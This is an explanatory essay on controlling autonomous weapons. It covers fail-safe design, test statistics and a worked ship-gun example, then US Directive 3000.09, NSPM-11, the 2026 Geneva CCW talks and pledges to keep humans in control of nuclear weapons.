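Designers also have to choose what the weapon does when it loses contact with its crew. For a drone that attacks vehicles, the safe choice is usually to stop attacking, since a missed target can be attacked later. If a gun serving as a ship's last defence against missiles stops firing, the ship may sink. A gun designed to stop would also give an enemy a reason to jam or damage the connection. A captain might reasonably let the gun keep firing, but only until its time limit runs out.

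All of this depends on the weapon staying within its limits, which has to be tested. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred perfect trials cannot rule out an error rate of one in 100. In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Showing that a new system does better would take about 61,500 trials without a mistake. Nobody will fly that many, so most of the trials have to be simulations, which include only the situations that someone thought to put in them.

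### A gun with a sector, a speed and a clock

For example, a captain who expects cruise missiles from the east might let the ship's gun fire automatically, but only at an object within 2 km, on a bearing between 60 and 120 degrees, moving faster than 200 m/s and on course to hit the ship. The permission would end after ten minutes or four bursts, whichever came first, and the gun would then need approval to fire again.

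| Object heading for the ship | Speed | Time to cover the last 2 km | What the gun does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile from the east | 300 m/s | 7 seconds | Fires automatically |
| Attack drone from the east | 50 m/s | 40 seconds | Waits for approval |
| Friendly F/A-18 from the east at 340 knots | 175 m/s | 11 seconds | Waits for approval |
| Friendly jet from the east, flying faster | 250 m/s | 8 seconds | Fires automatically |
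| Cruise missile from the west | 300 m/s | 7 seconds | Waits for approval |

The speed condition is the most useful one. The computer can fire at fast objects, which leave people almost no time to decide, unless the crew vetoes it, but it needs the crew's consent to fire at slower objects, which are also the most likely to be friendly.

The sector and the time limit reduce the number of friendly aircraft exposed to automatic fire. Suppose six friendly jets fly at the ship faster than 200 m/s during a 12-hour watch, from random directions and at random times. A gun left in automatic mode for the whole watch, covering every direction, would fire at all six. If the gun covers only a sixth of the horizon and is automatic for only ten minutes, or 1/72 of the watch, it would fire on average at 6 × 1/6 × 1/72 of a jet per watch, which is one jet every 72 watches.

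The real figure would be worse because friendly jets don't arrive at random. A captain turns on automatic fire during an attack, when jets are most likely to be chasing missiles toward the ship or hurrying back. Planners could avoid much of this risk by routing returning aircraft through a corridor outside the sector, which was missing in Iraq.

The limits also have a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. The crew have at most 7 seconds to approve firing at a missile from the west, minus the time the gun needs to aim and fire. A sector is therefore a good choice for a ship off the coast of Yemen, where missiles come from a known direction, but a poor one for a ship that an enemy can attack from all sides.

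### Judgment and control

"Meaningful human control" is one of two competing phrases for how much human involvement is enough. It is a proposed standard under which people must have enough information, time and power to determine how force is used. The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting it in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, along with any that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

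The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment here means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require manual control of the weapon.

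The nouns, "judgment" and "control", differ more than the adjectives attached to them. A commander can exercise good judgment in launching a missile that nobody can recall, and then have no control over it. Someone who insists on control would ask what the commander can still determine after the launch, or how tightly the launch settings determine what happens next. The captain in the example would probably pass either test, because the captain knows where the missiles and the friendly aircraft are likely to be, has had hours to choose the settings, and can turn the gun off.

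Both phrases are open to interpretation, so it matters who interprets them. Under the American wording, the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons. A treaty requiring meaningful control would give other governments grounds to complain, but they would first have to agree on what the term meant. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that states lack shared definitions of human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and meaningful human control. Drafts that diplomats discussed in Geneva in 2025 combined the rival terms into "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which makes a compromise easier to sign but doesn't clarify what it requires.

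### The case nobody foresaw

Opponents of relying on advance limits object that the person who sets them doesn't know about the particular attack. According to Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It is hard to see how a commander can weigh the harm to civilians in an attack whose time and place are unknown.

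Defenders of advance limits can reply that soldiers have always had to decide early. An artillery shell takes time to land and a cruise missile may fly for an hour, so a bus may reach the target after the launch. The law judges commanders by what they knew and could reasonably expect. A commander can also narrow the limits until the details of each case no longer matter. A ship's captain, for example, doesn't need to know which missile the ship's gun will shoot at, because the right response to every missile heading for the ship is the same.

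This reply is good for the gun but weak for a weapon that searches. A shell lands roughly where someone aimed it, so the bus is at risk only if it is near that point, whereas a searching weapon can attack anything in its area that matches its criteria. The gun's sector covers about 2.1 square kilometres for ten minutes. A loitering munition patrolling a 20 km by 20 km square for two hours has about 2,300 times the exposure, measured as area multiplied by time. If it patrols over land, its area will also contain far more civilians per square kilometre than the sector of a gun pointing out to sea.

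The argument for relying on limits set in advance is weakest for weapons that target people. A soldier who is fighting can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and limits on the weapon's area or duration of operation don't help it detect the change. A commander could restrict the weapon to places where only enemy soldiers are present, but some of those soldiers may surrender.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

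The Pentagon's directive makes several of these limits compulsory. It requires tests and procedures to give sufficient confidence that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If its radio link is down, it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

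The weapon must also work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Its display must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do by itself. When engineers change the software, they must check that the safety features still work. According to the directive, these measures are meant to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, rather than to achieve the lowest possible risk, which would require a weapon that never engaged anything.

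The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. A general rule that a person must approve every shot would forbid the Phalanx gun's automatic mode and any weapon that attacks by itself once jamming has cut it off from its operators. The department chose to regulate how it approves and tests autonomous weapons, and let the amount of human involvement vary from one weapon to another.

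Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon again before it enters service, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially.

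Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review if they defend a base or vessel with people on it against time-critical or saturation attacks and target equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies.

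The exemption makes sense for weapons that have little time to act and shoot mainly at uncrewed machines. But crewed aircraft presumably count as materiel too. A Patriot battery that misidentifies an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile is still being used as the exemption describes, to defend a site against a time-critical attack, even though the attack isn't real. So the directive requires less scrutiny from senior officials in the one area where American weapons have a documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft. Ordinary testing may well catch such faults, and senior officials might miss them, but the review would at least make someone outside the programme ask how the weapon tells a missile from a jet.

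The exemption depends on how a commander uses the weapon as well as how engineers built it. A commander who wanted to use a ship's defensive gun to hunt for targets ashore would need specific approval. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. According to the Congressional Research Service, laws passed in successive years require the defense secretary to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify it of any waiver. None of these laws specifies what the directive must contain.

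The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

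GAO also questioned officials on ten AI projects, which covered target recognition and other tasks such as surveillance. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. Still, the directive relies on monitoring to show when a weapon's surroundings have changed enough that it needs new tests.

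### The revision that was due in September

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* records that President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without releasing it, in which case the law would require it to notify Congress.

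The memorandum gives only general guidance on the revision. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the revision must respect the chain of command. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action "as needed". This definition doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a particular shot, since a commander could satisfy it by correcting the settings after a bad engagement.

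The rest of the memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. Similarly, the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

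Anthropic, an AI company that supplied the Pentagon, refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The company considered its models too unreliable to run such weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court later upheld this blacklisting, according to a C4ISRNET headline (2026).

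In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process legal requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which would be useful because much of what is known about these weapons comes from the few accidents that led to an inquiry.

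It is unclear how the requirement to allow intervention would apply to a drone that nobody can reach because of enemy jamming. If Congress meant it strictly, such a drone would have to stop when it lost contact. If the drone only needs a radio that works when nobody is jamming it, the requirement would change little. The Arms Control Association also points out that the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the department has cut by two-thirds. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the House and Senate had still not agreed on a final bill in mid-November.

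### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text for the convention's review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the text as setting out "elements for an instrument" that could be the basis for negotiations. The experts agreed partly because they left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

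Early on 21 November, the review conference gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries favoured binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

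The United States opposes a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. US officials have also warned that the country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia has long maintained in the talks that the laws of war already cover these weapons and need no additions.

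Russia is right that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but those laws don't specify how long a weapon may search or how wide an area it may cover, and a commander's control depends on those details. The American point about accuracy is a fair objection to banning every autonomous weapon. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that bans some and sets limits for the others, because a more accurate weapon could still operate within the limits.

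The Red Cross has proposed a treaty of that kind. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people directly, and it would restrict the rest. The Red Cross argues mainly that commanders will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians if they can't predict or limit what a weapon will do. The treaty would not outlaw the gun in the example, which fires at fast objects in a small area for ten minutes, but it would probably outlaw a drone that searches a town for people who look like soldiers. Anews reports that after the conference the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations in October.

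Verification is a more serious problem for a treaty than the arguments either government has made, because an army can remove the need for human approval by changing a weapon's software. Some violations would leave physical evidence, such as a wrecked drone with a targeting computer and no radio. Records of target selection could also show who approved each target, if a government were willing to hand them over. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet states have largely kept to it. However, few of them had much to gain from breaking it, whereas many armies want autonomous drones.

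Before the conference, Human Rights Watch and two other campaign groups had argued for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. They blamed years of stalemate on governments that used the consensus rule to block progress, and warned that armed forces would meanwhile make these weapons part of their normal practice. The two-year mandate leaves the consensus rule in place. If the United States and Russia still object in 2028, supporters of binding rules will have to settle for something weaker or negotiate a treaty elsewhere without those two countries.

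### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further in promising human control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons, perhaps because they give up less by doing so. A country that can retaliate after an attack gains very little by letting a machine launch its missiles.

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons, as War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* notes. Britain promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. In a paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Countries at a summit in Seoul in September 2024 endorsed a statement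 on military AI that repeated this idea. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counts 60 signatories, including all three of these nuclear powers but not Russia or China.

China accepted a narrower commitment two months later. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't mention the warnings and assessments on which a leader would base that decision. It is not a treaty, and the Future of Life Institute doubted soon afterward whether such statements would keep their force under new governments.

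The most precise American rule was in the Biden White House's framework of October 2024, which required a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum behind that framework, "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly included the framework, because the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) describes itself as fulfilling a section of NSM-25. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no nuclear rule to replace it, though the classified annex it ordered may contain one.

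The remaining statutory provision is section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which amounts to a consent rule. Under the section, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons.

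But section 1638 is weaker than the rule that is no longer in force. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists its title as a "Sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion and isn't legally binding. Even the passage that declares US policy uses "should" and not "shall". The section also covers less. It protects the execution of a president's decision and the checks on whether an order is genuine, but it contains nothing about how the president learns of an attack. All five of the well-known false alarms arose at that earlier stage. An AI system could merge satellite and radar data into one misleading score without conflicting with section 1638.

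| Rule or pledge | What it protects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Human control of informing and executing decisions | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US framework, October 2024 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decision | Almost certainly rescinded |
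| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | Human action in executing the president's decision | In force as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Not law in mid-November |

The Senate committee's draft would replace a statement of policy with a ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Under the draft, AI could presumably still supply the evidence for a decision to launch or detonate.

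International rules on AI in early warning would be even harder to check than rules on drones, because the software runs inside some of a country's most secret facilities. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) concludes that agreements to limit this use of AI are unlikely, since verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. It suggests that each country should manage its own risks by preferring uses of AI that allow time for human review and that operators can isolate if they fail. Software that schedules maintenance easily meets both criteria, but software that scores an incoming attack during a 15-minute flight may not, because the officer reading the score has only about three minutes to question it.

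*Advancing governance at the nexus* (SIPRI, 2025) argues that governments should look beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and work out what level of human control they require. For early warning, a useful rule would require that officers be able to see each sensor's data without relying on the program that combines the data, much as the duty officers could in November 1979.
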